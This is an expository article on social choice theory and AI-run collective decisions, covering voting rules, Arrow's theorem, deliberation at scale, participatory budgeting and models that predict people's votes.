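# Social choice and collective decisions run by AI at scales beyond human institutions

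## How groups decide, and what limits the size of human institutions

Social choice theory is the study of how people who disagree can reach one decision. It covers national elections, jury verdicts, shareholder votes and committees that divide a budget. For most of the theory's history, people carried out nearly every step themselves, and computers did little more than count ballots. Large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, write and converse, can now do more of the work. They can interview a resident about a planned road, sort 4,000 letters about it into themes or draft a compromise, all of which used to take hours of human work.

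A group decides by choosing from a set of options, called alternatives. For example, a town of 20,000 adults might have a main street that jams every morning, and its council might have three alternatives: build a bypass, widen the street or do nothing. Each adult has a preference ranking, an ordering of the alternatives from best to worst. The town must turn these 20,000 rankings into one decision.

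### Voting, deliberation and exchange

In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues name voting, negotiation and deliberation as ways to make political decisions. The town could use any of them.

Voting needs a voting rule, a function that takes everyone's ballots and returns a winner, a set of winners or a collective ranking. Different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Suppose a town is choosing between building a bypass, widening a road and doing nothing. 40% of residents rank the bypass first, widening second and doing nothing last. Another 35% rank doing nothing first, then widening, then the bypass. The remaining 25% want widening most and the bypass least. If the option with the most first places wins, the town builds the bypass. If the option with the fewest first places is eliminated before a runoff, widening drops out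 and doing nothing beats the bypass by 60 to 40. If the town compares the options in pairs, widening wins, because it beats the bypass by 60 to 40 and doing nothing by 65 to 35.

In deliberation, people give each other reasons before they decide, and some of them change their minds. They may also change the set of alternatives. For example, a resident who explains that most of the morning traffic is parents driving to one school has added a fourth alternative, a school bus.

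Exchange with payments takes into account how much people care, which a simple majority vote does not. Suppose the bypass is worth $100 to each of 6,000 households and would cost each of 400 households beside the route $5,000 in noise and lost property value. If each household votes its own interest, the bypass passes by 6,000 to 400, although it creates $600,000 of value and destroys $2 million. If the winners had to compensate the losers in full, they would drop the plan. But when payments are allowed, rich households can offer more than poor ones, and anyone who expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate the damage.

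All such arrangements are called mechanisms. A mechanism is any fixed procedure, such as a voting rule, that turns what people report into an outcome, with or without payments. An open-ended conversation becomes a mechanism only when someone sets a rule for how it ends.

Some residents lose under every procedure, and their taxes still help to pay for the road. Legitimacy is the right of a decision to bind them anyway. Perceived legitimacy is their belief that it has that right, and the two can come apart, since people may accept a rigged count that they know nothing about or reject an honest one. (The section "When a decision run by AI has the right to bind people" deals with where that right comes from.)

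### More participants

"Scaling" collective decisions can mean including more participants, making more decisions, choosing among more options or deciding faster. A different shortage limits each of these.

Vote counting works well for large groups, including national elections with many millions of ballots, but discussion becomes impractical as groups grow. If each of the town's 20,000 adults spoke for three minutes at one meeting, the meeting would last 1,000 hours. Writing doesn't solve the problem if everyone has to read everyone else's contribution, because the number of readings grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Five people would need 20 readings, a thousand would need 999,000, and the town would need about 400 million.

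Human institutions therefore reduce the size of the group. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes the usual trade-off between depth and reach. Citizen juries and similar bodies give tens or hundreds of people good information and real discussion, while referendums and online consultations reach far more people in less depth. Small groups also need rooms, briefing papers and skilled facilitators, and Summerfield and colleagues note that large in-person events are expensive and time-consuming to organize.

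Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that human mediators can compete with an AI system in groups of up to five, but that no human could combine twenty, a hundred or a thousand opinions. This claim is too strong, at least for the lower numbers. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long written responses on a land-use dispute. Weinberg calls this job previously impossible for a city government, but at five minutes a response, one person could read them all in about eight working weeks, and a city could pay for that. It is harder to keep 4,000 arguments in mind well enough to see which of them agree, and harder still to repeat the exercise after people have replied.

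Tessler and colleagues propose a way to keep the groups small. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each of ten clusters of tables, then for all the clusters together. Residents could inspect all 111 statements. Tessler and colleagues say the design still needs testing, and they warn that aiming for wide endorsement in a large crowd may produce short, bland statements.

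### More decisions

A person who can follow one question well may not have time to follow ten. The California Secretary of State's voter guide for the November 2024 election covered 10 statewide propositions and ran to 143 pages, 65 of them the text of the proposed laws. At three minutes a page, that is about seven hours of reading, not counting local measures or judicial contests. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) had 14 propositions and 175 pages. Wagner (2026), in *Feeling overwhelmed by your ballot?*, notes that Californians have had to decide more ballot initiatives than voters in any other state. The measures can also be hard to understand. In a survey by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), nine in ten likely voters agreed that the wording of citizens' initiatives is often too complicated and confusing.

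In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall describes acquaintances who research the top of the ballot, skim a few propositions, and then guess on the rest or leave it blank. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

Investors with shares in many companies also have more to vote on than they can study. They face thousands of shareholder proposals a year, and many of them rely on two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, which according to Hall hold over 90% of the market for such advice. Hall also cites research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS might swing the result by 20 percentage points. Limited attention was therefore already shifting power before AI was involved. People who cannot study every question rely on someone else's judgment, and an adviser that most of them rely on has a lot of influence over the result.

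### More possible options

The council's list had only three alternatives because somebody had shortened it. A real bypass has a route, junctions, a speed limit, and perhaps a toll, noise barriers and a cycle path. Ten yes-or-no choices about such features allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different roads. Asking residents to rank them all is impractical, since even ten alternatives can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. If an alternative can be any piece of text, such as a policy statement or a draft law, the list has no natural limit.

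Institutions cope by having a few people write the options and everyone else choose among them. California's propositions are readable only because each is a single finished text that voters accept or reject. But this format doesn't let voters link their answers across measures. The 2026 ballot had one measure to impose a one-time tax on certain taxpayers and another to prohibit certain retroactive state taxes, and a voter who might have wanted to answer one in light of the other had no way to say so on the ballot. Whoever writes the options also has power over the result, because an alternative that never reaches the ballot cannot win. Planners, lawyers and committees hold that power largely because drafting an option and estimating its cost takes them weeks.

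### Faster decisions

The United States spent about eleven years changing how it decides who gets a donated kidney. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that sets the rules, had been offering kidneys mainly by time on the waiting list. As a result, long-lasting kidneys often went to people with few years to live, and short-lived ones to young patients who would later need another.

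According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, its board ordered a full review of kidney allocation, with public hearings, in 2003. A first plan would have ranked patients by the years of life they stood to gain. Respondents found it too complex because a patient's priority could change sharply from one offer to the next. The committee then turned to matching donors and patients within 15 years of age, but in August 2011 it was told that this conflicted with the Age Discrimination Act. The plan released for public comment in September 2012 gave the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of adult patients with the longest expected survival. By then the committee had run more than 50 simulations, hundreds of people had taken part, and 92,696 patients were on the waiting list. The new system took effect on December 4, 2014, according to UNOS,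 the nonprofit that operates it.

Tessler and colleagues say the process took 20 years, which the official dates do not support. They may have confused its length with the age of the old rules, which UNOS (2008) described as more than 20 years old when it asked for comments on replacing them.

Machines could now speed up the simulations and the sorting of comments that took up part of the eleven years, but much of the delay came from objections that nobody had foreseen. In Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the researcher David Robinson recalls a patient with polycystic kidney disease whose healthy habits had kept their kidneys working longer. The patient argued that a system favoring the young would reward this care with a lower place in the queue. Such objections take time to surface because people have to hear about the plan and see what it means for them.

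The same thing happens on a small scale in experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements a group can accept. Tessler and colleagues report that it wrote a group statement in seconds, while human mediators took minutes, but a full round on one question still took about 15 minutes because people had to write, read, rank and criticize. An organizer can shorten that time too, but Weinberg warns that processing 50,000 responses with an AI system in 48 hours may produce a tidy report while skipping the slow review that helps people understand each other.

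### Fishkin's trilemma

The best-known account of these limits is the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, a conflict between three goals: political equality, where everyone's views count equally; mass participation, where as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, where participants think the issue through. Familiar institutions that achieve two of these goals tend to fall short on the third.

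In the town, a referendum on the bypass would give equality and participation. But with one vote in 20,000, each resident would have almost no chance of changing the result, and so little reason to spend an evening reading the traffic study. Open public meetings would give deliberation to anyone who wants it, but not equality, because the people who came would be those with free evenings or a house beside the route. The council could instead draw 200 residents by lot, brief them and let them argue for a weekend. Everyone would have the same chance of selection and the discussion may be excellent, but 19,800 people would have no part in it.

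The trilemma is a generalization about institutions and what they cost to run, and Fishkin thinks a society could escape it by paying to do so. With the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, he proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would receive a stipend to discuss the issues in small groups. An impossibility theorem, by contrast, is a proof that no procedure can meet a stated list of conditions together, so cheaper labor can't overcome it.

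For the town, groups of ten would mean 2,000 groups and 2,000 facilitators. Fishkin's colleagues at Stanford have built an automated moderator to fill that role. He told The Creative Process that the platform had run in about 60 countries and achieved the same goals as human moderators, though he helped to create it. Even if he is right, automation saves only the facilitators' time, and an eight-hour day of discussion still takes 160,000 hours from the residents.

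### The roles AI can take

AI can enter the process at six points, and they differ in whose time they save.

| Role | Work in the road case | Human limit it eases | Power it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Asks residents what they want and follows up on the answers | Interviewers' hours | Some, because the questions steer the answers |
| Proposer | Drafts routes and packages of features | Experts' drafting time | Much, because a missing option cannot win |
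| Counter | Tallies ballots, or sorts written comments into themes | Clerks' and readers' hours | Little for ballots, which people can recount; more for comments |
| Mediator | Drafts a statement for residents to rank and criticize | Facilitators' hours | Some, through the wording, though residents keep the vote |
| Delegate | Reads the documents and votes or bargains for one resident | The resident's own time and attention | Much, unless the resident checks its choices |
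| Decider | Picks the road with no further vote | The delay of a final human decision | The decision itself |

Most of the power that participants or officials lose goes to the operator, meaning whoever builds, configures and runs the system. The power to count and summarize what people say is easy to underrate. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighborhood. A summary may fold those 200 into a general heading such as "community impact", and people who read only the summary will not know that anything is missing. Weinberg adds that many public bodies lack the staff to check such a system, and routinely waive the right to audit it or use that right poorly.

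The delegate is the role that addresses the problem with California's ballots, voters' limited attention, because it reads the documents for them. For the same reason, it is also the role in which voters are least likely to notice a mistake. When Hall built an AI adviser for shareholder votes, small changes in the wording of its instructions noticeably shifted its recommendations. Investors who leave ISS for such a system may exchange its views for those of the person who writes the instructions.

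The kidney system is already a decider in a limited form. For every donated kidney, a computer ranks the patients within each priority group by points. The 2012 proposal gave one point for each year of waiting, four for having donated an organ and up to 202 for patients whose immune systems would attack most donors' kidneys. Organ procurement organizations must offer the kidney in that order. The computer applies the rule, but people spent eleven years arguing over it, including how many points a year of waiting should earn. A language model that also set the points would take over that work.

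## Voting rules and why more computing power does not escape Arrow's theorem

If the town handed its ballots to a machine, somebody would still have to choose the voting rule, and the road vote had a different winner under each of three rules. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so even a much more capable machine could not find one that does.

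### Five voters, two winners

Suppose five voters choose among A, B and C. Three rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, C second and A last. A wins by majority, since three of the five rank it first.

The 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving points by position, a rule now called the Borda count. With three alternatives, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A gets 6 points from its three first places. B gets 3 points from the voters who rank A first and 4 from the two who rank B first, so it wins by 7 to 6. C gets 2. This result is defensible because nobody ranks B last and two voters rank A last.

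If C withdraws, a first place earns 1 point, and A beats B by 3 to 2. C's presence changed which of the other two won, even though C had no chance of winning.

C is directly below B on all five ballots, where a slightly worse copy of B would be. B's supporters could therefore win a Borda election by nominating a worse copy of their favorite. A language model can write fifty such copies in minutes, so a group that lets AI propose alternatives needs a voting rule under which adding copies cannot change the winner.

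### Cycles and the Schulze method

Comparing the alternatives in pairs avoids this trick, because C plays no part in the vote between A and B. But pairwise majorities can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. If three voters have the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, so whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another.

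A chair who knows the rankings can then choose the winner by setting the order of the votes. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first, B wins.

In 1997, Markus Schulze proposed a method for choosing a winner when majorities form a cycle. It works best when the majorities differ in size, as they do when four voters rank A>B>C, three rank B>C>A and two rank C>A>B. These majorities also form a cycle.

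| Comparison | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 3 |
| B over C | 7 | 2 |
| C over A | 5 | 4 |

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines a path from one alternative to another as a chain of such comparisons, and the strength of a path as the strength of its weakest link. The strongest path from A to B is the direct one, with 6 votes. The direct link from B to A has only 3 votes, but the path through C has links of 7 and 5, so its strength is 5. A therefore ranks above B by 6 to 5. A also ranks above C, by 6 (through B) to 5, and B ranks above C by 7 to 5. The result is A>B>C, which in effect overrules the narrowest majority, the one for C over A. In Condorcet's three-voter example all the links are equally strong, so the method returns a tie.

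Schulze counts more than 200 organizations that used the method in October 2026, with over four million members in total. They include the Debian software project and several language editions of Wikipedia. The Habermas Machine, the AI mediator from the previous section, also uses it. Schulze also proved that adding copies of an alternative cannot change which of the others wins. In the five-voter example, A wins with or without C.

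The winners under the Schulze voting method are easy to compute. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2021) showed that most of the work is building the table of pairwise results, and that finding the winners afterwards takes little longer than reading the table. For 20,000 residents and 1,000 alternatives, a simple program would make about ten billion comparisons, which a laptop could handle easily.

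Even so, five of the nine voters prefer C to A, and the Schulze method ranks A above C. If B withdrew, C would win. As with the Borda count, a third option can change how two others are ranked, though this happens less often with the Schulze method.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow stopped testing rules one at a time and asked which rules could meet several conditions together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their usual modern form:

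- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity (or weak Pareto): if everyone ranks one alternative above another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of any two alternatives depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
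- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose every strict preference also appears in the collective ranking, whatever the others think.

With three or more alternatives and any finite number of voters from two upwards, no rule meets all five.

Arrow's independence condition compares two sets of ballots over the same alternatives, although people often explain it with an alternative that drops out, as C did above. The Borda count fails this test too. If the two B voters change their ballots from B>C>A to B>A>C, A rises to 8 points and overtakes B, which stays at 7, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

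Pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved that every rule that meets the other four conditions produces, for some set of ballots, a cycle through all the alternatives, so no alternative is clearly first.

A common proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one alternative above another whenever all the group's members do, however the other voters rank them. The group of all voters is decisive by the unanimity condition.

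A group that can decide one pair of alternatives against everyone else's opposition can decide every pair. Suppose a group gets A ranked above B although everyone outside it ranks B above A. By independence, it gets this result whenever opinion on A and B splits that way. Now suppose the group's members rank A>B>C, while the outsiders all rank B above both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B, because the group gets its way, and B above C, because everyone agrees on that. It must therefore put A above C. This holds whichever way the outsiders rank A and C, so by independence the group can always impose A over C. Repeating the argument with the alternatives in other roles gives the group power over every pair.

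Any decisive group of two or more people also contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose we split the group into Reds and Blues, and the Reds vote A>B>C, the Blues B>C>A, and everyone else C>A>B, as in Condorcet's cycle. Reds and Blues both rank B above C, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts A above C, it agrees with the Reds against everyone else, so the Reds alone are decisive. If it doesn't, A is no higher than C, which is below B, so B is above A. Only the Blues wanted that, so the Blues alone are decisive. Starting with all 20,000 of the town's residents, fifteen halvings leave a single decisive person, who is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

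*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. If a rule has no dictator, there is some set of ballots on which no voter fully controls the result. Bonifacio then uses independence to rearrange those ballots until every voter prefers one option to another but the collective ranking puts them in the opposite order.

### Why the theorem covers an AI counter

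Arrow's proof covers every function from individual rankings to a collective ranking, whether a clerk or a trillion-parameter neural network computes it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats whole AI systems as such functions and cites research that trains neural networks on ballots to discover new voting rules. A learned rule may violate Arrow's conditions less often than the Borda count does on the ballots that real voters cast, which would be useful. But it will still violate at least one of the conditions on some ballots.

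Adding voters doesn't escape Arrow's theorem either. Bonifacio notes that the step in the proof that leads to a single dictator can fail when there are infinitely many voters, but every real society has a finite number.

One might object that a town only ever has one set of ballots. In 1952 the economist Ian Little argued that if people's tastes changed, there would be a new collective order, and nobody should demand that it resemble the old one. An AI judge that weighed each dispute afresh would fit Little's view. It would also be giving up independence, and this has costs even in a single election. Whoever adds or removes alternatives can change the winner. Voters may also gain by lying: if the two B voters really think B>A>C, they can make B win the Borda count by moving A to the bottom. Borda reportedly answered this complaint by saying that he had meant his method for honest people.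 (The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the section "How AI changes the manipulation of collective decisions" covers, shows how general the problem is.)

Arrow's theorem assumes that a voting rule receives only rankings. An AI system can also use information from interviews, letters and cost studies. The ways around the theorem involve different inputs or weaker conditions on the rule, and AI changes how practical some of them are.

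### Opinions that fit on one line

Majority voting is safe if the combinations of rankings that produce cycles never arise. Suppose the town is choosing a speed limit of 25, 35 or 45 miles per hour. Each resident has a favorite and likes the other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if all preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majorities never form a cycle. The winner is the favorite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are lined up by their favorites.

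The town's opinions about the bypass fit this pattern because widening the street lies between building a bypass and doing nothing, and no resident ranked it last. Condorcet's three voters don't fit it, because each alternative is somebody's last choice, and the pattern requires that nobody rank the middle alternative last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, confirms that no ordering of the three alternatives makes these voters' preferences single-peaked.

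Some political theorists hope that discussion can lead people to see a question as mainly about the same thing, such as cost, even if they still disagree about how much to spend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues with evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect. Automated moderators could let many more people take part in such discussions.

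Simulating the discussion would be cheaper still, but it doesn't seem to work the same way. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of language models with human citizens' assemblies. The models began with about a third of the humans' diversity of views, and deliberation then brought the humans closer together but drove the models further apart. The study did not test single-peakedness directly, but it is a reason to doubt that discussion among models can replace discussion among residents.

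AI can also make this escape harder. Three speed limits can be ordered along a line, but three road plans that differ in route, toll and noise barriers usually can't. As an AI proposer adds more packages like these to the ballot, the options become less likely to all fit on one line.

### How much people care

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the five voters score the alternatives from 0 to 100 instead. The three voters who prefer A give A 60 and B 55, while the two who prefer B give B 90 and A 10. B wins by 345 to 200, which seems fair if the A voters hardly mind B winning.

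But the A voters may simply be cautious with numbers. If they had expressed the same feelings as 100 for A and 40 for B, A would have won by 320 to 300. The ballots don't show which of these scores are on the same scale as the B voters' scores. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". The economist Amartya Sen later showed that scores remove the impossibility only if the strengths of different people's preferences can also be compared.

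Grades such as "good" and "poor" don't have to be added up. Each alternative can instead receive its median grade, the middle one when its grades are sorted. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover such ballots. They still depend on voters meaning roughly the same thing by "good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people may apply very different standards, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

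An AI interviewer could give the words a more consistent meaning across residents by asking everyone the same concrete questions, such as how many extra minutes of driving they would accept to keep trucks away from a school. This would improve the evidence, but somebody would still have to decide whether a minute of a retired resident's time counts the same as a minute of a night-shift nurse's. A system that infers intensity from free text makes such decisions implicitly, so its operator would be choosing how much each resident's preferences count, perhaps without knowing it. The system may also overestimate how strongly eloquent residents feel.

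### Drawing lots

A lottery drops the assumption that the same ballots always lead to the same result. In the simplest version, a machine draws one ballot at random and adopts its ranking. A would win the five-voter election with 60% probability and B with 40%. In Condorcet's cycle, each alternative would have one chance in three, and it is hard to find a fairer result. Arrow's theorem still holds for each draw, since the person whose ballot is drawn is a dictator on that occasion, so the method is fair only because every ballot has the same chance of being drawn.

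Other lotteries give more weight to majorities. A maximal lottery sets the odds so that no alternative has a positive average margin of votes over the one drawn. For the nine voters above, it chooses A with probability 5/9, C with probability 3/9 and B with probability 1/9.

AI adds little to a lottery, because ordinary software can calculate the odds and a town can hold the draw in public. A language model that gives different answers to the same ballots is also a kind of lottery, but nobody chose or published its odds. Lotteries suit small, repeated decisions, where luck evens out. They are less suited to deciding where to build a road, because the road lasts for decades and residents on the losing side may not accept that chance put it there.

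### Giving up a condition

One could relax the demand for a proper ranking by requiring strict preferences to be consistent but not ties. The group could then count A level with B and B level with C while preferring A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows creates an oligarchy. The group prefers one alternative to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any of them prefers the opposite. The rule is hardly democratic if the oligarchs are few, but if they are all 20,000 residents, a single objector can stop the town from ever preferring the bypass.

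Independence is easier to give up. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have forbidden a voting rule from using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that Nader was a relevant alternative, since he was a candidate and people had views on him. This is a good argument, and practical rules do give up independence. They differ in how much power this gives to whoever writes the list of alternatives. The Schulze method gives that person less power than the Borda count does, because it isn't affected by copies of an alternative.

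John Kemeny's rule is another candidate, and computing power does matter for it. The rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. For the nine voters, A>B>C disagrees with three people on A and B, two on B and C, and five on A and C, for a total of ten. Every other ranking has at least twelve disagreements.

The number of rankings to check grows from six with three alternatives to about 2.4 quintillion with twenty. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Many real elections are easier because a program can rule out large families of rankings at once. AI systems can help by writing better programs and finding good rankings quickly. A town should still ask for a proof that no better ranking exists, since a ranking that is almost the best may have a different winner.

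With unlimited computing power, the town would get the exact Kemeny ranking every time. That ranking would still place A above C, even though five of the nine voters prefer C to A, and C would still win if B withdrew.

### When a group must give reasons

Councils and courts also have to explain their decisions, and majority voting can fail there too. Suppose three council members agree that the town should build a bypass only if it would cut traffic (p) and the town can afford it (q).

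| | p: cuts traffic | q: affordable | p and q: build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each member of a group holds consistent opinions, but a majority accepts each of two claims and a majority also rejects their conjunction. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proved that better counting can't remove the dilemma, because no procedure can handle every consistent combination of opinions, treat all members equally, settle every claim by the same standard from the opinions on that claim alone, and always return complete and consistent conclusions.

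As with Arrow's theorem, the problem disappears if opinions are orderly enough. For example, List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, for each claim, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other.

The dilemma matters for an AI system that must write one coherent rationale for a group. If it follows the majority on the reasons, it will recommend a bypass that two of the three members oppose. If it follows the majority on the conclusion, it will reject the bypass but can't give a reason that most members share. It could also look for the consistent position that contradicts the members least, an approach similar to Kemeny's rule, but here the three members' own positions tie with four contradictions each.

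A human clerk would face the same choice and would probably notice it. A language model can write a coherent paragraph that misreports the council, saying that it welcomed the traffic benefits but had concerns about the cost, when most members thought the town could afford the road. Publishing the votes on each claim beside the rationale would let readers catch the error.

### The method of equal shares

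The town can build only one road, but it can divide a budget among many projects. Many cities do this through participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on them. The usual rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so a majority with similar tastes can decide how nearly all of it is spent. A proportional rule gives each group of voters with shared views influence in proportion to its size.

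The method of equal shares does this by splitting the budget equally among the voters. A project can be funded only from the shares of people who voted for it. In each round, the method calculates, for each project, the highest payment ρ that any supporter would make if they split the cost as equally as possible. If supporter i has bᵢ left, ρ is the amount at which the payments min(bᵢ, ρ) add up to the cost. Dividing the cost by ρ gives the project's effective vote count, in which a supporter who can pay only half of ρ counts as half a vote. The project with the highest count wins, its supporters pay, and the next round begins.

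The website *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives an example with 11 voters and a budget of €1,100, so each voter has €100.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Usual rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike path | €700 | 7 | Funded | Funded |
| Outdoor gym | €400 | 6 | Funded | |
| Park | €250 | 5 | | |
| Playground | €200 | 4 | | Funded |
| Children's library | €100 | 3 | | Funded |

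Under the usual rule, the bike path and the gym use up the whole budget. Nearly the same people voted for both, and the four voters who wanted projects for children get nothing. Under equal shares, the bike path's seven supporters pay €100 each and have nothing left. The gym's six supporters are all among those seven, so it can't be funded. The park has two supporters with money left, but their €200 doesn't cover its cost. The playground's four supporters then pay €50 each, and three of them pay €33.33 each for the library.

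Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the method uses approvals to choose a set of projects without ranking them for the whole group. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, proved that the method guarantees proportional representation to groups with common interests and that a computer can run it quickly. The method can also show every voter what their share paid for.

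The Swiss city of Aarau used the method in 2023, when 1,703 people voted on how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs. The method funded 17 projects, ten more than the usual rule would have, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024). That count somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since it tends to replace one expensive project with several cheap ones. The same study found that it often drops one of the four most popular projects. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that even voters whose projects lost found such methods fairer. But only 808 people answered the survey after the vote, and they may have been the more enthusiastic ones.

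Equal shares can also leave money unspent. In the example, the four voters who wanted projects for children have €100 left, too little to fund any remaining project. Cities therefore usually add a completion step, such as gradually raising everyone's share and rerunning the count as long as the result stays within the real budget. Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024), in *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, propose letting voters exceed their shares by a limited amount, which gives up some proportionality to avoid wasteful results.

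## Learning and predicting what people want

A participatory budgeting ballot, like California's list of propositions, doesn't let voters make one choice depend on the outcome of another. A voter can't say, for example, that she wants the playground only if the park isn't funded.

### More packages than anyone can rank

The ten yes-or-no features of the bypass allowed 1,024 different roads. With 20 yes-or-no questions there are 1,048,576 possible packages, and a resident who looked at one per second without stopping would need about twelve days to see them all.

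Twenty separate answers are enough if nobody's view on one question depends on the outcome of another. Otherwise, voting on the questions one at a time can produce the outcome everyone likes least. Suppose the town can afford two of three projects: a bypass, a swimming pool and a library. Three residents each want a different pair, and all of them think paying for all three would be the worst outcome. Each project gets two votes out of three, so the town approves them all.

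A model can describe such preferences with far fewer numbers than there are packages. Suppose it has one number for each of the 20 measures, showing how much a resident wants it, and one for each pair, showing how much combining the two adds to or subtracts from their value to the resident. These 20 + 190 = 210 numbers give every package a score. The model will be wrong wherever three or more measures interact in ways the pairs don't capture, but an interviewer can hope to estimate 210 numbers.

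Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by choosing what to ask them. A group often doesn't need everyone's full ranking to make a decision. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) gives efficient ways to find an approximate Borda winner and an approximate Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise votes. Under the Borda count, an alternative earns a point whenever a voter ranks it above another, so its share of wins in randomly chosen pairs estimates its score. Asking about only some pairs shortens each vote, but people still have to answer new questions for every new decision.

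### From sample answers to predicted votes

Virtual democracy makes decisions by predicting how people would vote. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes three steps. The organizers collect each person's choices in example cases, fit a model that extends those choices to new cases, and, when a real decision comes up, predict how each person would rank the options and apply a voting rule to the predictions. An earlier project used this approach with 1.3 million people to decide what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. It merged their models into one because a car would not have time to run them all.

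Several of the same researchers then tried the method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes on surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations such as food pantries. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) report in *WeBuildAI* that a dispatcher might place over 100 donations on a busy day, and that 20% of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the food because dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient. Over a year, donors, recipients, volunteers and staff (23 participants at first) built models of how they thought the food should be shared.

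Each participant spent an hour on 40 to 50 questions. Each question showed two imaginary recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and the participant chose which should get the food. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a recipient's score. Software adjusts the weights to fit the participant's choices and allows for some inconsistency when two scores are close. The finished model can rank hundreds of recipients. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who completed the study, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

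*WeBuildAI* reports test results on 50 new comparisons for 14 of these people. The learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average, ranging from 56% to 94%. For the volunteer whose learned model scored 56%, a handwritten rule reached 80%. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy in the same project at about 90%, which seems a little optimistic given these figures.

The models voted by Borda count, with weights that the participants had proposed. On average, the participants gave 46% of the voting power to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each of their models held about 15% of the voting power. The people who ate the food had no models. A human dispatcher saw the top twelve recipients, with an explanation of each ranking, and made the final choice. In a test on past donations, the system shared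 the food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without longer drives.

### How well language models predict votes

The food model needs options that can all be described by the same few features. A language model can read a policy written as a sentence, so it can predict votes on proposals that have little in common.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment that Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo ran with volunteers recruited online during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 participants chose between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices, about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants. They then gave the models traits of each person in the other half, such as age, sex,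 education, location and political ideology, and had them predict that person's choices. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, and three others about 70% of the time.

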